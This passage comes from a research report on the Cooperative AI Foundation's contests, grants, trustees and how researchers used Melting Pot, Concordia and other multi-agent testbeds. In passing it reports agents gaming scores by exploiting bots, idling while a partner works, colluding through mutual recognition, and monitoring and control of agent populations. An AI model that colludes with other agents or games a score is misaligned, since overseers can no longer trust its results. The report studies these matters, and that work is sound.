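Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 classic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between developers accounted for more of this variation than differences in model size, reasoning ability or generation. Over time, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash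 models. A later model, even one from the same company, may therefore behave quite differently from Gemma 2.

Whether models cooperate depends on the rules of the game as well as on the model. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all six of the recent models they tested consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once. (Emanuel Tewolde had also taken part in the Concordia contest.) Affonso's players met for ten rounds, so they could benefit from cooperating if others reciprocated, which may explain part of the contrast. It can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, when no one could punish a defector.

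Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The most effective changes were binding contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and mediators, who act for any player who delegates to them. Letting the same players meet repeatedly worked much less well once partners varied, which matters because the contest's central problem was cooperation among strangers. The 2024 organisers kept the rules fixed and looked for scaffolding that would make an agent cooperate, but with capable models, designing better institutions may achieve more.

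A stronger model would not necessarily have scored higher. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites conflicting earlier results on reasoning models, which responded better to incentives to cooperate in one study but became free riders in a public goods game in another. Downes et al. suggest that better reasoning moves a model toward whatever the stated payoffs reward. If so, a capable model should do well in scenarios where cooperation is rewarded and exploit its partners where it isn't, so the organisers' choice of scenarios would matter more than it did with Gemma.

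Downes and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard this is to test. They had 540 agents from three model families draw on a shared stock, and some agents had to take enough to stay solvent. None adopted a strategy of taking the maximum, and 22% to 32% of those with a solvency requirement went bankrupt. The agents seemed to respond to the story about conserving a common resource rather than to the actual payoffs. But because of a design flaw, one agent's withdrawals never affected another's, so the experiment contained no real social dilemma. Downes and colleagues now want researchers to use mixed-motive settings to train models as well as to test them, whereas the Concordia contest used such settings only for testing.

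The contest's methods therefore carry over to the models of late 2026 better than its numbers do. Researchers can still hold the model fixed, hide the test scenarios and compare every entry with a simple baseline. The average of 0.426 and the penalties for persuasion or negotiation come from Gemma 2 9B in 14 scenarios. The winning designs may not keep their advantage either, because scaffolding that keeps a small model on its goal could be unnecessary for a model that stays on it unaided.

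## The foundation's grants, its trustees and DeepMind's role as a funder

Both contests ran on Google DeepMind's software, but the Cooperative AI Foundation spent most of its grant money on other work. By July 2025 it had published 17 grants worth about $3.7 million. The two whose descriptions mention Melting Pot account for 4% of that sum, and no description mentions Concordia. The company is linked to the foundation mainly through two trustees and three advisers who hold posts at Google DeepMind. In June 2026 the company also became a funder by joining the foundation and others in a call for research proposals.

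### What the published grants paid for

In December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants, worth about $3.1 million in total. Nine are in dollars and add up to $2,722,119, and the other three come to £176,370 and €172,000, converted here at round rates of $1.25 to the pound and $1.08 to the euro. In July 2025 the foundation published five more grants, worth about $0.6 million at ten Swedish kronor to the dollar (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The table sorts all 17 by their descriptions.

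| What the grant paid for | Grants | Approximate value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Melting Pot contest** | 1 | $134,000 | 3.6% |
| **A project described alongside a Melting Pot rewrite** | 1 | $12,500 | 0.3% |
| **New tests or measures, neither tool named** | 4 | $1,155,000 | 31% |
| **Other research, neither tool named** | 11 | $2,386,000 | 65% |

Only the contest grant clearly paid for work on one of the tools. The smaller grant, £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London, was for research on opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to guide what its opponents learn. The foundation describes the lower-compute rewrite of Melting Pot scenarios as "related but independent work", so its money may not have paid for the rewrite.

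The grants in the third row of the table are the most informative because they paid other people to do the same kind of work as Melting Pot and Concordia. The largest, $450,000 to the University of Washington and Berkeley, included a benchmark for how language models negotiate, deceive and reason morally in conversation with people. A University of Michigan team received $347,424 to develop better measures of cooperation for both reinforcement-learning and language-model agents. It plans to measure how much weight agents give to others' welfare and how competent they are at promoting it. The University of Washington received another $293,574 for a project on how self-interested agents develop norms, which includes building test environments such as GovSim, a simulation of shared resources.

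The fourth of these grants, about $64,000, went to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to find practical ways of measuring the capabilities that make AI systems good at coercion. The foundation had worried about coercion from the start, but neither contest measured it. The foundation also gave £74,344 to the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models acquire goals such as spite during training. Both projects began after the contests.

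The four grants for new tests and measures are worth more than eight times the contest grant, so the foundation probably wasn't trying to get everybody to use Google DeepMind's tools. But the small share for Melting Pot doesn't show that the foundation had doubts about it. The foundation prefers research that is important, tractable and neglected, and it counts work as neglected if it probably wouldn't happen without support. Google was already paying for Melting Pot's development, so by this standard a charity had little reason to fund more of it and a better reason to fund a contest on cooperation.

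The descriptions are also short and contain little detail about software. The Michigan team, for example, could test its reinforcement-learning agents in Melting Pot without the foundation mentioning it. The 4% figure therefore measures funding for projects openly connected with the tools, and the amount that supported their use may be higher.

### What the tally leaves out

The biggest omission from the tally is the Concordia contest, which the foundation organised as one of its own activities and for which it published no grant. The contest took staff time, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists staff costs of £381,545 and events costs of £249,931 for that year. The accounts have no separate figure for the contest, and the year's other events included a summer school for 46 people and a retreat for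 38, both in California. The accounts also don't put a value on the time that seven Google DeepMind researchers spent as co-organisers, or show the computing support that contestants received through the company's sponsorship.

The grant lists also leave out PhD fellowships, which cost £278,142 in 2024, more than a quarter of everything the foundation awarded that year. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants and gave eight of them full funding. For 2026 it chose another 14, one of whom plans to build a testbed for agents doing research and development, with tools for detecting collusion (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The foundation also gave £54,544 to MATS and £14,533 to PIBBSS, two training programmes for early-career researchers.

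The audited accounts offer a rough check on the tally, since they include the fellowships and training programmes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records £110,044 for MIT and £10,000 for Khan. The foundation awarded a total of £2.84 million across 2023 and 2024, so these two grants again make up about 4%.

The published lists are also out of date. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had made four more grants that it had not yet described, and its blog has a post dated 20 April 2026 about its grants.

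In 2024 the foundation received a little more than 350 applications and funded three, with two more awaiting revision. Outsiders can't see the rejected applications, so they can't tell whether the low share of grants involving Melting Pot means that the foundation was steering away from the tool or that researchers weren't interested in it.

### Who approves the money

A grantmaking committee that includes external advisers recommends which applications to fund. According to the 2024 accounts, the trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000, and the executive team decides on smaller ones. Most of the published grants are above £50,000, so the trustees now make the final decision on most of the money.

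The 2023 accounts put the threshold for trustee approval at £200,000. If that rule already applied when the foundation approved the MIT grant, the decision belonged to the executive team, not the trustees. Lewis Hammond, who was acting executive director for part of that year, was also one of the contest's organisers. This overlap is understandable because the foundation counted the contest among its own four major projects of 2023 and paid MIT to help carry it out. The grant therefore reflects what the foundation wanted to do, and is very little guide to what independent applicants were asking for.

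Google had no obvious financial influence over the foundation in the contest years. In 2023 all of the foundation's donated income, £1,948,409, came from its founding donor, Macroscopic Ventures. In 2024 the donor paid another $3.0 million, roughly all of the foundation's income that year, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. A charity in this position can refuse a company much more easily than a university group that needs the company's sponsorship, but it can't so easily refuse its donor. One of the foundation's current trustees, Jesse Clifton, is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

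The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to depend less on one source of funding. Its advertisement for a chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), made building "a diversified funding base" part of the job. On 8 September, *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, who was then working on strategy at the UK government's AI Security Institute, would take the post in October. The foundation had planned interviews with trustees and a final meeting with the full board, so the trustees presumably had a large say in the choice. The announcement mentions no tie between Goebelbecker and Google DeepMind.

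### The trustees, the advisers and the agenda of 2020

The table gives the posts that the Cooperative AI Foundation lists for its trustees and advisers.

| | With a post at Google DeepMind | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustees** | Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel | Gillian Hadfield (chair; Johns Hopkins University), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Jesse Clifton (Macroscopic Ventures), Audrey Tang (Taiwan's cyber ambassador) |
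| **Advisers** | Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques (also University of Washington) | Noam Brown (OpenAI), Jakob Foerster (Oxford), Kate Larson (University of Waterloo), Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon and Oxford) |

OpenCharities, a website with data on registered charities, lists five trustees and leaves out Horvitz. Google DeepMind's share of the board is therefore two in six or two in five. Leibo is the lead author of the original Melting Pot paper and one of the four people who make most of the changes to Concordia.

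Dafoe and seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020, before the foundation existed. They sorted the skills needed for cooperation into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and rules. Of the eight, Dafoe and Graepel are now trustees of the foundation, and Hughes, Larson and Leibo are advisers. DeepMind researchers had already done much to define cooperative AI before the foundation began funding it.

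The board has changed since the contests. Until March 2025 it consisted of the five founding trustees: Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei resigned that month. In May Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair and Tang joined, and in June Clifton replaced Donnelly. Graepel became a trustee in October 2025, ten months after the Concordia contest ended. The board that oversaw both contests therefore included the chief executive of one of Google DeepMind's main competitors and a senior scientist from another large technology company.

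The board's balance has moved toward Google DeepMind now that Amodei has left and Graepel has joined. Graepel and Dafoe, the two trustees from Google DeepMind, can't outvote the other four, but they may have more influence than their number suggests when the board discusses multi-agent research, because Graepel specializes in it and Dafoe helped found the field. The foundation doesn't publish how its trustees vote or what they argue.

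The foundation's strategy includes engaging with leading AI laboratories so that research on cooperation can inform what they build, which is hard to do without people who work there. The foundation also says that it funds and produces research with the world's leading experts on the subject. About 30 "leading researchers" came to its 2023 retreat, which it reported had strengthened connections between academics and corporate laboratories. Because the field is so small, a rule that excluded everyone with a company post would exclude many of the people best able to judge an application.

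This overlap fits the partnership reading, in which people who share an interest pool their expertise and the charity gets access to the laboratories it hopes to influence. It fits the agenda-setting reading equally well, because the people who designed the tools also advise the charity that promoted them. Their view of the subject could prevail without anyone applying pressure, since people who wrote a research agenda together will probably find similar proposals interesting. In its accounts for both years, the foundation itself says that its research will help in "setting an agenda for the field" and that it organises retreats partly to support this.

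Telling these readings apart would require a case where the interests of the company and the charity clearly conflicted. The grants for new tests come closest, since a company eager to protect its benchmarks might not have wanted the charity to fund alternatives. Jaques, who works at both Google DeepMind and the University of Washington, even shared the $450,000 grant for a new language-model benchmark with Sergey Levine of Berkeley, though the money supported a university project, not the company's software.

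### Grants to advisers

Jaques is one of three advisers who have received grants. Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon got $500,000 and Foerster's at Oxford got £166,370. The three grants come to about $1.2 million, or 31% of the published total. All three started between 2021 and 2023. The foundation planned to give some of its informal advisers official roles only in 2024, so the three may well have received their grants before they became official advisers.

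The Cooperative AI Foundation lets its advisers, affiliates and contractors apply for grants, according to its call for applications, *Research Grants 2025* (2025). The call states that external reviewers will "play an important role" in assessing these applications. The foundation doesn't disclose the reviewers' names to applicants. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, confirms that the charity has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest but doesn't include the text.

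The accounts for 2023 and 2024 report no related-party transactions, which are dealings between a charity and its trustees or people and organisations close to them. This is useful evidence against self-dealing, but it has little bearing on whether trustees or advisers influence the research agenda, because recommending a favourite benchmark isn't a transaction.

### The $10 million call of 2026

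On 11 June 2026 the foundation, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation) and ARIA (a British government research funder) opened a call for proposals on the safety of many interacting AI agents. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. It offers up to $10 million, nearly three times the combined value of the foundation's 17 published grants.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or focused project, or for between $300,000 and $1 million for something more ambitious. Projects last one or two years. A company can take part as a partner, but a university or other nonprofit has to lead. The research falls into four areas:

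- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments for testing groups of agents, such as virtual marketplaces.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents gain new capabilities, become unstable or fail.
- **Agent infrastructure:** whether systems for identity, reputation and commitment hold up under attack.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do.

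The research agenda, which the Technion, an Israeli university, reproduces in *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), puts testbeds first as a remedy for "the first major bottleneck": without realistic and repeatable environments, researchers can't easily compare progress in the other areas. Leibo and colleagues made much the same case for Melting Pot five years earlier. The funders still see a bottleneck, which suggests they don't think the existing tools have solved the problem, at least for large populations of agents with different owners.

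According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three papers inspired the call, each from a different partner. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised agents instead of a single system. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* proposes infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without a middleman. The foundation's own *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes new kinds of failure, including conflict and collusion.

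The 2026 call treats collusion between agents as a danger to study, whereas in the 2023 contest a team could raise its score by building agents that recognised one another and cooperated at the bots' expense. The call focuses less on making one agent a better cooperator and more on what happens when thousands of agents interact. That focus is closer to the foundation's worry about differential progress than either contest's ranking was.

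Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, and the joint funders consider them. The first criterion is whether a proposal fits the research agenda. Others include scientific quality, cost, the team's expertise and whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. The partner that pays for a project may add its own conditions. The announcements don't break down the $10 million by partner, so Google's share of the money and of the decisions is unclear.

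*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for funding this research. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, and Google DeepMind thinks the complexity of interactions between agents is growing faster than researchers' understanding of them. The company adds that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and that independent researchers are needed to keep safety standards transparent. It also has an interest in the results because its agents will have to deal with those of its competitors.

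### Money compared with software

Funding research gives Google DeepMind a different kind of influence from supplying software. Anyone can install Concordia without the company's approval, but the $10 million is limited, so the funders have to reject some applicants before their research exists. A researcher who thinks Concordia's haggling game is a poor model of a market can rewrite it, though others may ignore the new version. Under the 2026 call, the same researcher could ask for $300,000 to build a better model from scratch, but would first have to persuade the funders that it fits their agenda.

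A funder can also influence a project for longer than a developer who releases free software can. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for a long project through a series of one-year awards and makes each new one depend partly on progress, whereas Concordia's developers can't withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

In other respects, a grant leaves researchers freer. The call doesn't require or even mention Melting Pot or Concordia, and Google DeepMind may end up paying for a replacement for its own tools. Award winners normally keep the rights to what they produce. Google DeepMind's staff make most of the design decisions in Concordia, but they share the choice of projects in the call with a charity, a government agency and another philanthropic funder.

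The partners expected to choose the winners in autumn 2026. The foundation's blog had listed no awards by 9 September, a month after applications closed. A testbed built on Concordia and one designed to replace it would both fit the call, so the choice between them is up to the funders.

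## How outside researchers used, rewrote or bypassed the tools

Researchers outside Google DeepMind have used Melting Pot's games more often than they have studied its central question of how trained agents behave among unfamiliar ones. Of eleven papers from 2024 to 2026 that used the suite, only three clearly tested agents in the held-out scenarios with the designers' bots. Most of the others trained agents together in one or more of the games and measured the results there. Eleven papers are too few to give a reliable proportion, and some have a Google DeepMind co-author.

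### Downloads and bug reports

Ecosyste.ms counted 1,283 downloads of Melting Pot in one month of 2025 and 2,768 of Concordia in a month of the same year. It also counted the copies of each project's code that GitHub users had made, finding 139 for Melting Pot and 211 for Concordia. Concordia is the younger project, but it was gaining bookmarks faster, with 309 in a year against Melting Pot's 117.

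Download counts are a poor measure of research, because automated systems also install packages and one person may install the same package many times. Bug reports give a better idea of who the users are. By 2025, users had reported 61 problems with Melting Pot from 36 accounts. One account's name matches that of Matthias Gerstgrasser, who had a Cooperative AI Foundation grant at Harvard for a project on cooperation. The foundation's description of the grant doesn't mention Melting Pot.

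### Studies that kept the strangers

*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) describes a language-model agent that forms hypotheses about the other players' strategies and acts on one only after it has proved reliable. The researchers tested it in 30 scenarios across four Melting Pot environments, without telling it which strategies the other players might use. Melting Pot's designers wanted people to study how agents handle unfamiliar players, but they hadn't built the suite for language-model agents.

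*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the 2023 contest's protocol to Commons Harvest, a game the contest hadn't used. Seven players eat apples from shared patches, where apples grow back faster when more remain nearby. Once a patch is empty, nothing grows back. In the test, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two bots that exploited the patches. The agent had an average normalised focal return of 1.63, significantly above all the baselines. The researchers had picked it as the best of ten training runs, so the figure is closer to the method's best result than to its typical one.

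The third study, *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025), used the held-out bots to test a training method on five Melting Pot tasks covering cooperation, competition and social dilemmas. The researchers compared their method with RPM, an earlier method for the same kind of generalisation, so at least a small line of research now addresses the designers' question.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) tested agents on an unfamiliar game, whereas Melting Pot's own scenarios keep the game the same and change the partners. It used six substrates, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma, and held one out for the test.

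### Studies that borrowed the games

Many researchers want to know how changing what agents value affects their behaviour, and they may not need to test the agents with strangers to find out. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses one game, Clean Up, to examine how a fairness objective affects agents with different degrees of altruism. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that have to cooperate without observing one another's rewards. It uses Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a third game, Escape Room, which together require volunteering, labour and restraint. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), which Joel Leibo co-wrote, estimates how much of their own reward agents can keep before cooperation breaks down.

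Mao and Perrault trained small language models on Clean Up and Commons Harvest in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026). They gave all the agents on a team the same reward, the total number of apples eaten. This removes the conflict of interest that makes Clean Up a social dilemma, because an agent that cleans gets full credit for the apples its teammates eat. The agents still have to work out who should clean and who should eat.

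At first the language models couldn't play at all. In one example, an agent faced west, had dirt to its north and fired its cleaning beam anyway. Over 5,250 decisions, the untrained model chose the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and never turned round. Mao and Perrault then gave the models a short menu of feasible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and used ordinary code for the walking and turning. They also trained a small add-on to the language model for each agent. In their main comparison, a team of seven went from no apples to about 93 in a 150-step episode. When all seven agents shared one add-on, the average was 0.1, because the same weights couldn't be trained for both cleaning and eating.

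Mao and Perrault also checked how the agents earned their scores. In Commons Harvest, training made the agents much better at keeping patches alive but barely raised the team's reward. In Overcooked, a cooking game from outside Melting Pot, one agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle, and the score was still high. The 2023 contest had already shown that agents can score well by exploiting bots, but in these games the score was misleading even though no agent could gain by exploiting another.

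Other researchers used the games for purposes their designers probably hadn't planned. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) is about giving computer-controlled game characters recognisable personalities. It tested how often a method could identify which of ten personas had produced a sequence of moves, rather than how well the characters cooperated. In Clean Up, the method was right 69% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

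*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compares people with GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest. Both groups had the same rules and available actions, but the people controlled their characters by remote desktop, while the language models received a written description of what was in view. Melting Pot's designers had checked their bots only against other bots, so studies like this could help show whether the behaviour they built into the bots resembles that of real people.

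Google DeepMind's published results can even influence which games later researchers study. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used four substrates, which the researchers picked by how much the scores of previously tested models varied. This is a sensible way to find games that separate good methods from bad ones.

Google DeepMind built Melting Pot as a broad suite to counter the habit of testing on only a few environments. It has more than 50 substrates, but at least nine of the eleven papers used Clean Up, some version of Commons Harvest, or both, which many users already knew. Testing is often this narrow elsewhere in multi-agent reinforcement learning. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 75 papers in the field, half of which used a single environment and another 30% of which used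 two.

### Faster copies of the games

The computing power or time needed for training is one reason to avoid the full suite. Guo, Shi and colleagues write in *SocialJax* (2025) that training in Melting Pot takes over 1,000 processors or a great deal of time. They also write that Google DeepMind never released its implementations of the baseline algorithms in the Melting Pot papers. Outsiders could download the games and the bots, but they had to write the algorithms themselves to rerun the published baselines.

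Several groups responded by rewriting the games in JAX, Google's open-source library for numerical computing. Usually, the game runs on ordinary processors and the neural network runs on a graphics chip, so data has to move between them. JAX lets researchers run both on the graphics chip, with thousands of copies of the game running at once.

The foundation's grant list mentions a rewrite of Melting Pot scenarios that needs less computing power, alongside Akbir Khan's project on opponent shaping. This is probably the code behind *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023). That paper used two of Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games, the family that includes the 2023 contest's Prisoner's Dilemma. *Leading the Pack* (2023), on opponent shaping with more players, cites a JAX library called Pax by Khan and several of the same colleagues.

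Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent can steer a partner that is still learning. Melting Pot's standard bots don't learn during a test, so the researchers couldn't use its scenarios to test this. In the prisoner's dilemma version, two ordinary learners each earned 5.56 per episode. When an agent trained to shape its partner replaced one of them, it earned 22.44 and the partner earned 21.49.

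The same method had a very different effect in the Coin Game, a relative of Melting Pot's Coins, where the shaping agent earned 4.63 and its partner lost 3.35. Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping, partly because very simple strategies succeed in it. The contrast between the two games illustrates the foundation's concern about dual-use skills.

Rutherford and colleagues included a similar set of games, called STORM, in their JaxMARL library. STORM is based on Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games but adds more randomness and lets users supply their own table of payoffs. It runs at about 2,500 steps a second with one copy and 15 million with 10,000 copies. They give no speed for the Melting Pot originals, so their headline figures, such as training 12,500 times faster, apply to other games. For research on mixed-motive games, they recommend testing on at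 least STORM's versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies (a game of pure conflict), which is a much narrower standard than Melting Pot's.

In SocialJax, Guo, Shi and colleagues directly compared how many steps per second the games could run when agents acted at random, on a machine with one high-end graphics chip and 14 processor cores.

| Game | Melting Pot, 1 copy | SocialJax, 1 copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
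|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| **Clean Up** | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

A single copy runs slower in JAX, so the speedup comes entirely from running many copies together. For complete training runs, Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax is at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot with publicly available training code. A billion steps of Coins took under three hours in SocialJax, compared with an estimated 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software. They calculated the Melting Pot times from measured speeds instead of completing the runs. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the two versions give agents different kinds of observation and need different neural networks.

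SocialJax is faster but leaves out most of the suite. It has nine environments, three of which are versions of Commons Harvest. Agents receive a grid of numbers instead of a picture, which is probably a small loss, since academic entrants in the 2023 contest had already shrunk the pictures to one pixel per square. The larger loss is the background population of unfamiliar bots used in held-out tests. Without it, researchers can test whether agents learn to cooperate with one another, but not whether they would cooperate with agents they didn't train with.

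In place of those tests, Guo and colleagues measure cooperative behaviour directly by counting cleaned river tiles in Clean Up and the apples still on the map in Commons Harvest. These measures have their own weaknesses. For example, agents that leave every apple for others score very well on conservation even though none of them eat. Guo and colleagues observed a milder form of this in their most altruistic agents.

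Faster training made it practical to compare many reward schemes. In one set of experiments, each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward $r_i$ and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ players:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $U_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ learns from. With seven agents and $s = 1/4$, an agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives each of the other six an eighth. In Clean Up, this produced a return of about 1,780, compared with 970 when agents pooled all rewards equally and zero when they kept everything. The Melting Pot baselines had already shown that sharing rewards helps in Clean Up. This experiment suggests that partial sharing works better than full pooling, probably because full pooling obscures which of an agent's own actions helped.

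SocialJax is only partly an outside project. Zihao Guo and several colleagues are at King's College London, and a British public research council funded the work, but Leibo, the lead designer of Melting Pot, is a co-author. He helped the academic group make versions of some Melting Pot games that need less computing power. These versions leave out the unfamiliar co-players that were central to the original.

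### Clean Up with hidden rules

Guo, Fang and colleagues, again including Leibo, reintroduced unfamiliar partners in a different form in *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026). They tested eight language models in expanded versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, where agents have to discover some of the rules themselves.

In the new Clean Up, agents pick up two tools in order, which allows 16 combinations of the four available types. Seven combinations have some effect on waste and the other nine do nothing. The effects can be assigned in $16!/9! = 57{,}657{,}600$ ways. Agents play the same version five times and can keep notes between attempts, but they can't talk to one another. To measure how widely they share the work, Guo, Fang and colleagues calculate an effective number of cleaners:

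$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all the cleaning. The formula gives 5 when five agents contribute equally and 2 when two agents each do half.

In teams of five copies of one model, this number fell over the five attempts for nearly every model. Agents noticed that others were cleaning and decided to concentrate on apples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games and kept more of its agents cleaning than the other models did. In the new Commons Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the scheduled end of the attempt, though Claude's teams lasted much longer.

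Guo, Fang and colleagues then put five different models into the same game. In Clean Up, where one agent can keep the river clean for everyone, the Claude agent kept cleaning after the others had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself. In Commons Harvest, where one agent can't save the orchard if the other four strip it, the Claude agent stopped holding back. It wrote in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

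This mixed game is closer to Melting Pot's original question than most of the studies that borrowed its maps. The strangers are products that people use, rather than bots designed to be stubborn or forgiving. The evidence is still thin, since Guo and colleagues tested each model on only three of the many millions of possible versions of each game.

### Concordia without code

Google DeepMind describes Concordia as useful for social science, AI ethics, cognitive neuroscience and economics, and for testing real digital services with simulated users. Cooperation research is one use among many. Researchers also use the software for psychology, as in the study of attitude change mentioned earlier.

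United Nations University introduced its form-based interface, the Concordia Simulation Builder, in May 2026. It released the source code later, after presenting a paper on the program at a conference in Porto. According to the university's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), the program has 38 ready-made templates, some adapted from Google DeepMind's own examples. They cover the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, game theory, cybersecurity and policy analysis. Users can run a simulation many times with different settings and export the results to a spreadsheet. They can also choose among language models from several companies or run one on their own computer.

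The interface changes who makes the choices in a simulation. Anyone who starts from a template accepts its author's view of the situation, much as contest entrants accepted the organisers' scenarios, but here the university wrote or adapted the templates and invites users to contribute more. The university also made two small changes to Concordia's game master and published its own fixed copy of version 2.4.0, which the builder installs automatically. The builder will therefore still have a working version if Google DeepMind changes the software again, as it did when it deleted the old contest files.

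The release includes nine completed sample runs, which demonstrate the software but don't show that the simulations predict what people do. An easier interface may lead to more studies before researchers agree on how to check them. United Nations University presents the builder as opening AI social simulation to everyone, but it is still unknown how many people have used it for published research.

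### Environments built elsewhere

Some groups built new environments instead of adapting Google DeepMind's. The best-known example is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. One of its creators, Max Kleiman-Weiner, received the foundation's grant for research on norms. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which language-model agents play fishermen who share a stock of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, and then they talk. The simulation lasts up to 12 months but stops early if the stock collapses.

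GovSim poses a problem like the one in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, but its agents can talk to each other, which Melting Pot's can't. It separately reports how long the stock lasts, how often it survives, the total catch, inequality and overuse. Readers can therefore see when a group got a high total by emptying the lake, which the focal return alone might not show. According to the summary of GovSim in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of shared energy, most groups of agents failed to preserve the stock.

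Although GovSim has no large company behind it, researchers now reuse its environment to study new questions, much as they do with Clean Up. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes conversation to study how five agents coordinate without it. *Relational Priors* gives agents different relationships and arranges them in chains, stars or trees.

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, keeps the agents fixed and compares rules, the reverse of the two contests. Six language models played five mixed-motive games, making more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows the average results reported by Tewolde in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation).

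| Rule added to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, with a longer chain of past partners** | 0.227 |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own recent history** | 0.321 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.587 |
| **A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it** | 0.695 |
| **Contracts that attach payments to actions** | 0.801 |

In the fishing example from the beginning, suppose the two skippers agree to a contract under which anyone who overfishes pays the other 3. If B holds back, A now earns 3 by holding back and 5 − 3 = 2 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A earns 0 + 3 = 3 by holding back and 1 by overfishing, because the two payments cancel out. Holding back is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, even though neither cares more about the other than before.

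Tewolde and colleagues proved that all the mechanisms can support cooperation among rational players under the same broad condition, that there is some outcome every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The large differences in the table therefore come from how well the models use each mechanism. Giving the models more information about past partners made the results worse, perhaps because the extra information was harder to interpret.

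Tewolde cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system could change the ranking. The games are also much simpler than a simulated village or marketplace. Cooperation among the players might harm outsiders, as when companies agree to fix prices, and CoopEval does not yet show whether it does.

Welfare Diplomacy (2023), another independent environment, changes the board game Diplomacy so that players benefit from looking after their own populations as well as from conquest. This makes peace worthwhile, but players are still tempted to attack. Two of the game's creators, Lewis Hammond and Jesse Clifton, also organised the Melting Pot contest, but the foundation's published grants don't include Welfare Diplomacy. More recent negotiation games go further in mixing cooperation with rivalry. They let players make private, non-binding deals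 while racing one another to secret goals.

### Where the contest entrants went

Tewolde is the clearest example of a Concordia contest entrant who stayed in the field. He became one of the foundation's PhD fellows and then developed CoopEval, which uses neither Melting Pot nor Concordia. The contest may have helped bring him into this community, but he was also a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where Vincent Conitzer's lab already studied cooperation with the foundation's support.

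One participant's career can't show what happened to the hundreds of others, and no published survey appears to have followed them. Even a complete list of their later papers wouldn't show whether the contests attracted new people to the subject or mostly people already working on it.

### What would have happened otherwise

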